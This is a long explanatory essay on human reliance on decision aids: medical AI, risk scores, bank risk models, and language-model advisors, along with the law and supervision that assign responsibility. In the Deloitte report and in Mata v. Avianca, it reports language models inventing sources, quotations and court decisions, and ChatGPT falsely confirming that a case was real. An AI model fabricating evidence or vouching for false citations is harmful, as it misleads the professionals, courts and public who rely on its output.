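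Lehman and colleagues (2015) largely answered that objection with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, and they cleared nearly the same share of healthy women either way. Because facilities had not adopted the software at random, the researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways. These radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers with the software than without it. By then, insurers had spent more than a decade paying for software with no demonstrated benefit in routine use. The result doesn't apply to the newer software in the MASAI trial, which changed how many radiologists read each mammogram.

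### Colonoscopies after the AI arrived

Routine records can also show how people's unaided work changes after a system is introduced, which few trials measure. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The centers were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

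| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to manage alone. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

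If the AI caused the fall, trials that compare days with and without AI can exaggerate its benefit. In the later period, doctors using the AI did about 3 points better than without it, but about 3 points worse than before it was introduced. The second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

The same figures raise a doubt about skill loss, since a change in patients or working conditions may have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. They did adjust for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The two centers with the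 highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be likely if those rates had been partly luck.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. A comparison with Polish centers that had no AI but went through the same suspension would have removed much of the doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declines after they use AI.

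*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. In the study, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent.

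After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31 percent. Among the experienced Norwegians, the margin of error for the change in odds runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they were still learning during their roughly two years in the study, and ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

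Both main studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. A quick fall in performance among doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience also looks more like a lapse of attention than the slow erosion of skill described in the theory of technology dominance. Retraining would do little for doctors who still have the skill but watch the screen less closely because they are used to a prompt. They might do better with a steady routine than with a tool that is available only on some days.

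### Risk scores in front of judges

In American courts, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and whether to demand money bail. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores. It also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it.

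Kentucky's pretrial risk assessment law changed less than its sponsors might have expected. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released rose from 63 to 67 percent, about a ninth of the 37-point rise that would have occurred if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge departed from it in about two-thirds of these cases. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect but then drifted back toward their old habits. Checking only whether every court had adopted the score would not have revealed this.

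The recommendation still had some influence. Albright found that Kentucky judges made different bail decisions after the change, even though they saw the same predictions as before with different recommendations attached. The judges were therefore responding to more than the information in the score. A judge can expect criticism if someone they release commits a crime, and an official recommendation offers some protection, as the score may have done for the Colombian credit committees.

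Stevenson found a similar decline in the use of risk scores when judges sentenced people for felonies in Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who departs from the score for that reason is pursuing a different aim rather than misjudging the risk.

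Judges' overrides are even harder to evaluate than doctors'. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial officers' release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't show who was right. Courts learn whether released defendants return but not what jailed defendants would have done, just as lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The records can therefore reveal mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions, and a judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter.

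### Usage records of AI advisors

A chat log records a person's questions and the model's answers, but usually not whether the person checked the answers or what they decided. It may not show the person's job either. Anthropic analyzed conversations with its model Claude in early 2025 and found that people asked the model to check their own work in only about 3 percent of them. This suggests that few people used it as a critic, though the conversations included private as well as professional use.

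The fullest workplace records come from customer support, where the stakes are lower than in hospitals or courts. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced a language model in stages. The model suggested replies during chats, and agents followed about 38 percent of them. With the model, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software failed and agents had to work without it, those who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

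Savings in professional work have been smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountants, financial advisers and lawyers. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time, about an hour a week. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before models could do long tasks alone, so the saving is probably larger now. Users may also have misjudged their savings, and may not have counted time spent fixing errors found later.

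Even a complete log would not show whether the advice helped. Suppose loan officers consult a model on the 200 hardest of 1,000 applications, and make mistakes on 15 percent of these and 5 percent of the rest. Their error rate is three times as high when they consult the model. But if they would have been wrong on 25 percent of the hard applications without it, the model prevented 20 mistakes. If officers instead consult the model mainly on routine applications, it could appear to help even when it doesn't.

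An organization can avoid this problem by building a comparison into its everyday records, as Penda Health did when it ran its model for half of its clinicians without showing them its output. A bank could similarly hide the model's assessment from the officer for a random 5 percent of applications and save it for later comparison. For the other applications, officers could record a provisional decision before consulting the model. The bank could then see when the advice changed their minds and, once the approved loans had been repaid or defaulted, how often the change was for the better.

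## Inquiries into failures of models and reports

An official inquiry can explain a single decision in detail, which usage records rarely do even though they cover millions of decisions. Investigators can demand emails, recorded calls and testimony, and trace a wrong number from the person who calculated it to the people who acted on it. But governments and companies rarely investigate a model that worked. Suppose banks adopt 1,000 models, rushing the approval of nine of the ten that later fail and 300 of the 990 that succeed. Investigators who studied only the failures would find haste in nine of the ten cases, yet only about 3 percent of the rushed models failed. Haste would still be a warning sign, since only one of the 691 other models failed, but banks that rejected every rushed model would lose 300 that worked in order to avoid nine that failed.

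Investigators also know which warnings came true. Those warnings look clearer afterwards than they did to people who were receiving many others.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. In 2012 this portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The losses became known as the London Whale, after one trader's nickname. The bank's own task force published its findings in January 2013. Two months later the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which drew on nearly 90,000 documents.

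According to the Senate report, the face value of the portfolio's contracts tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In mid-January the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its Value at Risk limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges that the bank raised the limit in anticipation of a new model that would produce a lower Value at Risk.

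The investment office wanted a new model because it believed the old one overstated the risk. That belief had some basis, since Berkowitz and O'Brien had found that most of the banks they studied reported figures that were too high. But the task force found that the person who built the new model had never built a Value at Risk model before and had too little support. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's description of the model, which required staff to complete a series of spreadsheets by hand, copying and pasting data from one to the next.

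One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5 percent of the average (105) but only 4.8 percent of the sum (210). The mistake halved every measured change, and because Value at Risk depends on how much prices and rates move, it made the portfolio look safer. According to Kwak, the model also understated risk by giving some rarely traded positions the same price day after day, so they appeared not to fluctuate.

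The model needed approval from an internal team, the Model Review Group. Calleam, a project-management consultancy, summarizes the task force's criticisms of this review. The reviewers relied mainly on test results from the investment office itself. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They noticed that the manual process was "error prone" but approved the model on the condition that the office automate the process, which it never did. The task force found that the office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly, and that they may have overlooked problems as a result.

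When the office began using the new model at the end of January, its Value at Risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The reviewers would have seen this drop in advance if they had run the comparison they skipped, but it might not have alarmed them, because the new model was meant to produce a lower figure.

### Warnings from other measures

Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, writes that the mistaken formula led to a significant understatement of the trading risk. The Senate report makes it hard to believe retellings that blame the formula for the whole loss, because several other measures did not contain the mistake and showed the danger.

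| Measure | What it showed in 2012 | How the investment office responded |
|---|---|---|
| Value at Risk, old model | Over the limit in January | Obtained a higher limit, then a new model |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the cost of credit insurance | Twice the limit in January, more than 11 times the limit by mid-April | Called the limit outdated |
| Estimate of an extreme loss over a year | $6.3 billion in February | A risk manager called the figures "garbage" |

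The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months. Managers raised one limit and explained away breaches of the others, and they might well have done the same if the Value at Risk figure had been accurate. But Dimon himself had to approve any increase in the bank-wide Value at Risk limit, so repeated breaches would at least have kept bringing the portfolio to his attention.

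The $6.3 billion estimate was for an extreme loss, not the expected one, and its closeness to the actual figure was partly luck. It had also risen so fast that the risk manager had some reason to suspect a calculation error, but he should have checked for one before dismissing the estimate.

In April the bank told investors that the office's average Value at Risk in the first quarter had been $67 million. On May 10 it disclosed heavy losses, returned to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million. The two figures come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the faulty formula alone.

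Kwak's most useful argument is that mistakes that understate risk are more likely to go uncorrected than mistakes that overstate it. If the formula had doubled the risk instead of halving it, the traders would have had to reduce their positions and would have demanded an explanation. Suppose a bank's models contain 100 mistakes, half of which raise the risk figure and half of which lower it. If staff find 90 percent of those that raise it and 10 percent of those that lower it, 50 mistakes will remain, and 45 of them will make the bank look safer than it is, even if nobody cheats. The audits of spreadsheets suggest that most large files contain errors, so it matters a great deal whether people look equally hard for both kinds.

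The magazine CFO reports that the task force found that some of the office's risk managers, who were responsible for challenging the traders, did not feel independent enough to do so. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, reports that the board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million over the loss. The bank also replaced the senior managers responsible and took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. Shareholders bore most of the cost, including more than $1 billion in fines from American and British regulators.

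An organization that investigates itself may also judge its leaders leniently. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force described its views of Dimon as consistent with his own conclusions about himself. In its filing, the bank warned that regulators and others might see the facts differently. The Senate subcommittee did, and accused the bank of misinforming investors and regulators as well as managing risk badly. The two reports give mostly the same account of what happened to the model, so that part is fairly well established.

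### When many firms make the same bet

A risk model can also fail because other firms have made the same trades. Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices and bet that the prices would converge. The gains on each pair were small, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it held about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital.

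Other firms had copied many of these trades. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, some of them had to sell, and their sales moved prices against everyone who held the same positions. The fund lost about $1.8 billion that month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed several of the partners, argues that other firms' copying did more damage than blind faith in a model. The fund had tested its portfolio against bad markets, but its historical data came from a time when fewer firms held the same trades.

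Suppose, as a simplified example, that a fund has 20 equally risky positions. If the correlation between any two is 0.1, the portfolio's typical swing is 38 percent of what it would be if all 20 moved together. If the correlation rises to 0.7, the swing is 85 percent of that amount, so the portfolio becomes more than twice as risky even though the fund has not changed any position.

Correlation was also central to the Gaussian copula, a model that banks used to value pools of loans before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks sold claims on these pools in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The value of the top layer therefore depended heavily on whether borrowers would default at the same time. In its simplest form, the model gives each borrower a score:

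*X* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*

Here *M* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve. A borrower defaults if *X* falls below a threshold set to match that borrower's chance of default. The correlation *ρ* determines how much of the risk is shared.

Suppose each borrower in a very large pool has a 5 percent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 15 percent default. If the correlation *ρ* is 0, the top layer will practically never lose money. The chance of a loss is about 2 percent if *ρ* is 0.1 and about 8 percent if *ρ* is 0.3. An investor who underestimates the correlation can therefore mistake a risky asset for a safe one. It is hard to estimate because mass defaults are rare.

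MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, drew on 114 interviews with market participants and found that many specialists in the banks distrusted this formula and used it anyway. Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, popularized the view that the formula brought down the financial system. He writes that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money, which suggests, contrary to the interview findings, that its users believed in it.

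Traders had practical reasons to use the model. They could quote prices to traders at other banks by stating the correlation it implied. Accountants and managers accepted its valuations, so a bank could record the expected profit on a ten-year deal at once and pay the trader a bonus for it. A trader with a more realistic model that nobody else used would have lost these advantages. Training people to be skeptical would not have solved this problem, because skeptics still needed a number that their colleagues would accept.

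Salmon's headline gives the formula too much blame. Lenders had also issued many bad mortgages, and house prices fell across the country at once. A different formula with an equally low estimate of the correlation would have been just as reassuring.

Supervisors could ask banks to use different models, but banks could then look for methods that lower their capital requirements. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) describes a test in which the Basel Committee gave 17 international banks the same invented portfolios. For one well-diversified portfolio, the banks' own models produced capital requirements ranging from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Yet the committee warned that the financial system could become less stable if every bank modeled risk in the same way.

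Suppose ten banks each have a 5 percent chance of missing a serious danger in any year. Together they will average one miss every two years, whether or not they use the same model. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will almost never miss a danger in the same year. If they share a model and therefore all its mistakes, all ten will do so about one year in 20. A supervisor who tests each bank separately would see no difference between the two cases.

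### Missing Covid cases

From September 25 to October 2, 2020, Public Health England, then the national health agency, unintentionally left 15,841 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures. Laboratories had sent their results as plain text files, and the agency loaded them into an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows per sheet. Each test took up several rows, and when a sheet was full, the remaining results were lost.

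The people concerned had received their results, but the contact tracers had not received their names and so could not promptly warn others who might be infected. In a working paper, the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas with many missing cases to similar areas with few, and estimated that the delay led to more than 120,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. The estimates assume that the areas were otherwise similar, but the delay in tracing is not in dispute.

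An automatic check could have compared the number of records received with the number loaded. Inspecting the spreadsheet would not have revealed the omission. Similarly, a lender can check an AI advisor's summary of a long file against a separate list of the borrower's debts.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Language models can also invent evidence for a conclusion. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed the rules and software the government uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations.

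The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited an unfamiliar book attributed to a colleague of his. The book did not exist, and neither did several other sources. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. Its reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. Deloitte refunded the last installment of its fee, about A$98,000, or 22 percent of the contract.

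The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations with such a flawed basis. The department may be right that the consultants' main findings came from their own examination of the system. But if removing 14 references changed none of the report's conclusions, those references probably did little to support them. A reader who took the long list as a sign of careful research was misled, even if every recommendation was sound.

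At five minutes per entry, one person could have checked in less than 12 hours whether all 141 sources existed. Reading each source to confirm that it supported the claim would have taken much longer.

### Invented court citations

Lawyers have made the same mistake many times, and judges have described it in public. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's injury claim, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. When the other side could not find the decisions, the lawyers stood by them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

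Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained several hundred cases from many countries by late 2025. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The database can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only cases where a court noticed the invented material and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with AI and then checked properly.

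Courts have been consistent about who is responsible.

| Case | What happened | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, England, 2025 | A solicitor filed his client's research; 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist | A lawyer must check the research, even if the client supplied it |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, 2025 | A lawyer used AI for an outline; another firm put it in a brief, and neither checked it | Both firms had to pay, about $31,000 in total |
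| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia, 2025 | A trial judge issued an order that relied on two nonexistent cases | The appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer it held responsible |

In each case the court looked for a person who should have checked the work, and did not accept the use of AI as an excuse. The California case also shows why a second reader may not check the work. The lawyers who received the outline did not know that AI had helped to write it, and presumably assumed that their colleague had looked up the cases.

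Michael Wilner, the retired judge who dealt with the California brief, admitted that its citations had at first persuaded him, or at least interested him. He discovered the problem only when he looked up the decisions to learn more. In Georgia, the trial judge signed an order that cited the invented cases, and the losing side had to appeal to get it overturned. Court cases are unusually well protected against such errors because an opponent has the motive and skill to find them, whereas a loan memo or a hospital's purchasing plan usually has no opponent.

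### What is new with language models

Some features of the older failures recur almost unchanged with AI advisors. JPMorgan's reviewers relied on tests run by the office that wanted the model, much as the lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation. The model's lower risk figure let traders keep their positions, and ChatGPT's invented cases supported the argument the lawyers were already making, so neither result gave its users a reason to look further.

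A faulty formula produces only a wrong number, which people must then explain or defend, while a language model can also supply an explanation, a quotation and a source. Readers have long treated such details as signs that someone did the research, but a language model can produce a false reference as easily as a real one.

A mistake in a spreadsheet is also easier to trace than one in a language model's output. JPMorgan's investigators could find the formula months later and see exactly what it did. A language model may answer differently the second time, so an organization needs to keep the original output and the documents the model received.

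Newer models can search for sources before they answer, which should make wholly invented references rarer. The mistakes that remain may be harder to catch, because a link to a real judgment will pass a quick check even if the judgment contradicts the memo's claim. A firm that responds to the Deloitte case only by confirming that each source exists will be protected mainly against invented references, which are becoming less common.

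The spread of a few popular models again raises the risk that institutions will share the same errors. Banks shared the Gaussian copula for one kind of valuation, but a lender, its auditor and its supervisor could all consult the same language model about almost anything. Switching to a competitor's model may not help much, since Chen and colleagues found that different companies' models made similar stock market forecasts. Suppose a model makes ten serious errors in a set of loan memos. A reviewer who independently catches 80 percent of them would miss two. A reviewer who uses a model prone to similar errors and catches only 30 percent would miss seven, even though every memo would be recorded as having had a second review. For facts recorded elsewhere, such as a court decision or a borrower's debts, the reviewer can avoid this problem by checking the court's database or the credit register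 instead of asking another model.

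## Law, bank supervision and mock juries: who answers for an assisted decision

Judges easily decided who was responsible for an invented citation, because a lawyer signs every brief. But a loan refusal or a diagnosis can involve a software company, a bank or hospital, and an employee, and each can blame another. Legislators, courts and supervisors have assigned responsibility differently in lending, banking and medicine. They wrote most of the rules before language models were in common use, and changed several in 2025 and 2026.

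### Reasons for refusing a loan

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require American lenders to give specific reasons to people they turn down. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored.

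A lender that uses a simple credit score can find its reasons for denying an applicant by subtraction. Suppose the score adds up points for income, time at the current address and past payments, and applicants who barely pass average 50, 30 and 40 points. An applicant with 45, 10 and 38 points falls short by 5, 20 and 2, so the main reason is time at the current address. The lender doesn't have to explain why that factor counts, but must name it even if its link to repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

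When a person makes the decision, the reasons given for it must relate to facts in the record that that person actually reviewed. Some lenders use a score to settle the clear cases and have an officer judge the borderline ones. If the officer refuses a borderline applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

Subtraction doesn't work as well for machine-learning models, in which the effect of one fact can depend on many others. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders not to use a model so complex that they could not give accurate reasons for adverse decisions, and said that not understanding their own model was no defense. The bureau also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

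In May 2025 the bureau withdrew this document and 66 others. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and sets out the bureau's new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The act and the regulation still require accurate reasons. The withdrawal mainly changes how likely the bureau is to enforce its old reading of them. Applicants can still sue, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, advises their lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents.

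A loan officer who consults a language model and then refuses a loan still makes the decision, so the reasons should be facts the officer reviewed. But if the officer read only the model's summary of the file, it is unclear which facts those are. Asking the model why it advised refusal doesn't help much, because its answer is another explanation after the fact and the lender has no formula to check it against.

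### Two European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a lender to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

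A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score worked.

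An agency may therefore produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract, national law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to ask for human intervention and contest the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a law blog, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior, in which a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court didn't set a percentage. Even if a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may have found the same weaknesses themselves instead of obeying the score. The bank could find out by having officers decide a sample of files before they see the score. If they approve 40 of 100 low-scoring applicants before seeing the score but only five afterwards, the score is causing many of the refusals.

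SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats advice from a bank's own language model. But the Court's reasoning suggests that an employee's signature will carry little legal weight if the employee nearly always follows the model.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's explanation to the customer was false, because it indicated that her credit was very good even though the operator had refused her.

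The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The company could instead tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

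Explaining a refusal by saying what would have changed it suits a credit score, which a company can recalculate with a higher income. A language model may give different answers to the same application. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 70 percent of attempts with an applicant's true income and 40 percent with a higher one. A bank that tests each income once has a 42 percent chance of seeing refusal turn into approval. If income made no difference and the refusal rate were 70 percent at both, that chance would still be 21 percent. The bank would need to repeat the test many times before telling the applicant that a higher income would have helped.

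### Bank supervisors and the models they cover

Lending law protects the applicant, while bank supervisors mainly want to protect the bank from its own models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called on banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to keep an inventory of their models, validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough independence and influence to force changes. JPMorgan approved its faulty London Whale model less than a year later, so the guidance did not guarantee a good review.

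On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, validation and effective challenge but gives each bank more discretion. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 guide for examining credit scoring models.

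The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Some exclusion is sensible because no bank could formally validate every spreadsheet, but Powell's auditors found a mistake of more than $100 million in a spreadsheet that was in use.

The agencies also left out generative AI (including language models) and AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. They expect each bank to choose suitable controls for these tools. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit score but not a language model that interprets the score for a loan officer. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information about both kinds of AI.

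There is a reasonable case for waiting, because the guidance concerns models that produce quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with later results, and an AI advisor's two-page memo is harder to score. But several of its principles would apply to an AI advisor with little change. Under the guidance, banks should monitor models they buy even when the supplier keeps the code secret, and should consider what happens if several models share a weakness. If a bank's lending, audit and risk staff all consult the same language model, they are exposed to the same weaknesses, whether or not the guidance covers that model.

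### Can the clinician check the recommendation?

Since 2016, American law has exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The main condition is that a clinician can review the basis of the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency applies the four conditions.

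The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily use, and it must support a health professional's judgment instead of replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

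To meet the last condition, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and what is missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary clinical facts can therefore avoid device regulation in practice, but one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours cannot. The agency cites automation bias, including errors of omission, as part of its reasoning.

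Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives only one recommendation still counts as a device, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add poor alternatives to a sound recommendation, but the clinician may have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

If software isn't a device, its maker does not have to show the agency that it is safe and effective, and the clinician becomes the main protection against its mistakes. The test's weakness is that it depends only on whether clinicians could review the advice, even if they don't. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could have checked the advice against their usual references, but errors planted in the advice made their diagnoses worse.

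A physician can't learn from a developer's general description of how it trained a language model why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. Linking each claim to a passage in a treatment guideline would help more, because the physician could judge whether the guideline supports the recommendation without knowing how the model produced it. This works only if the physician opens the link. The exemption also depends on the software's intended use, which leaves it unclear how the exemption applies when a physician consults a general chatbot that its maker never offered for diagnosis.

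### How mock jurors assign blame

A physician may care more about being sued than about how a regulator defines a device. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice.

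When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection. Some legal scholars had expected liability law to push physicians toward standard care, making them reluctant to follow unusual advice from an AI. These results suggest that the pressure is weaker than those scholars expected, and that a physician who departs from standard care takes a greater legal risk if an AI has recommended standard care.

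In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a cancer. When no AI was involved, about 56 percent sided with the patient in the bleeding case and 65 percent in the cancer case. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had still found nothing, about 73 and 79 percent did. When the AI had also missed the problem, about 50 and 64 percent did, which was not significantly different from the results without AI.

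Participants therefore judged the radiologist's mistake more harshly when the AI had given a warning, but the lack of a warning did little to excuse it. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient, from about 73 percent to about 49 percent in the bleeding case and by much less in the cancer case.

These reactions give radiologists a reason to order more tests. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and two of the patients have cancer. If the radiologist orders follow-up tests for all 100, nobody can later complain that a warning was ignored. But 98 patients undergo unnecessary tests, which they or their insurers pay for. In the reliance formula, fear of blame raises both *a* and *b*. That can still help patients if the AI is much better than the radiologist, but radiologists would defer even when they had good reason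 to disagree.

Neither experiment reproduced a trial. Participants read short descriptions and answered without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors. They always knew that the patient had come to harm, which makes any decision look worse. Because many claims settle before trial, insurers' and lawyers' beliefs about juries may affect physicians more than verdicts do.

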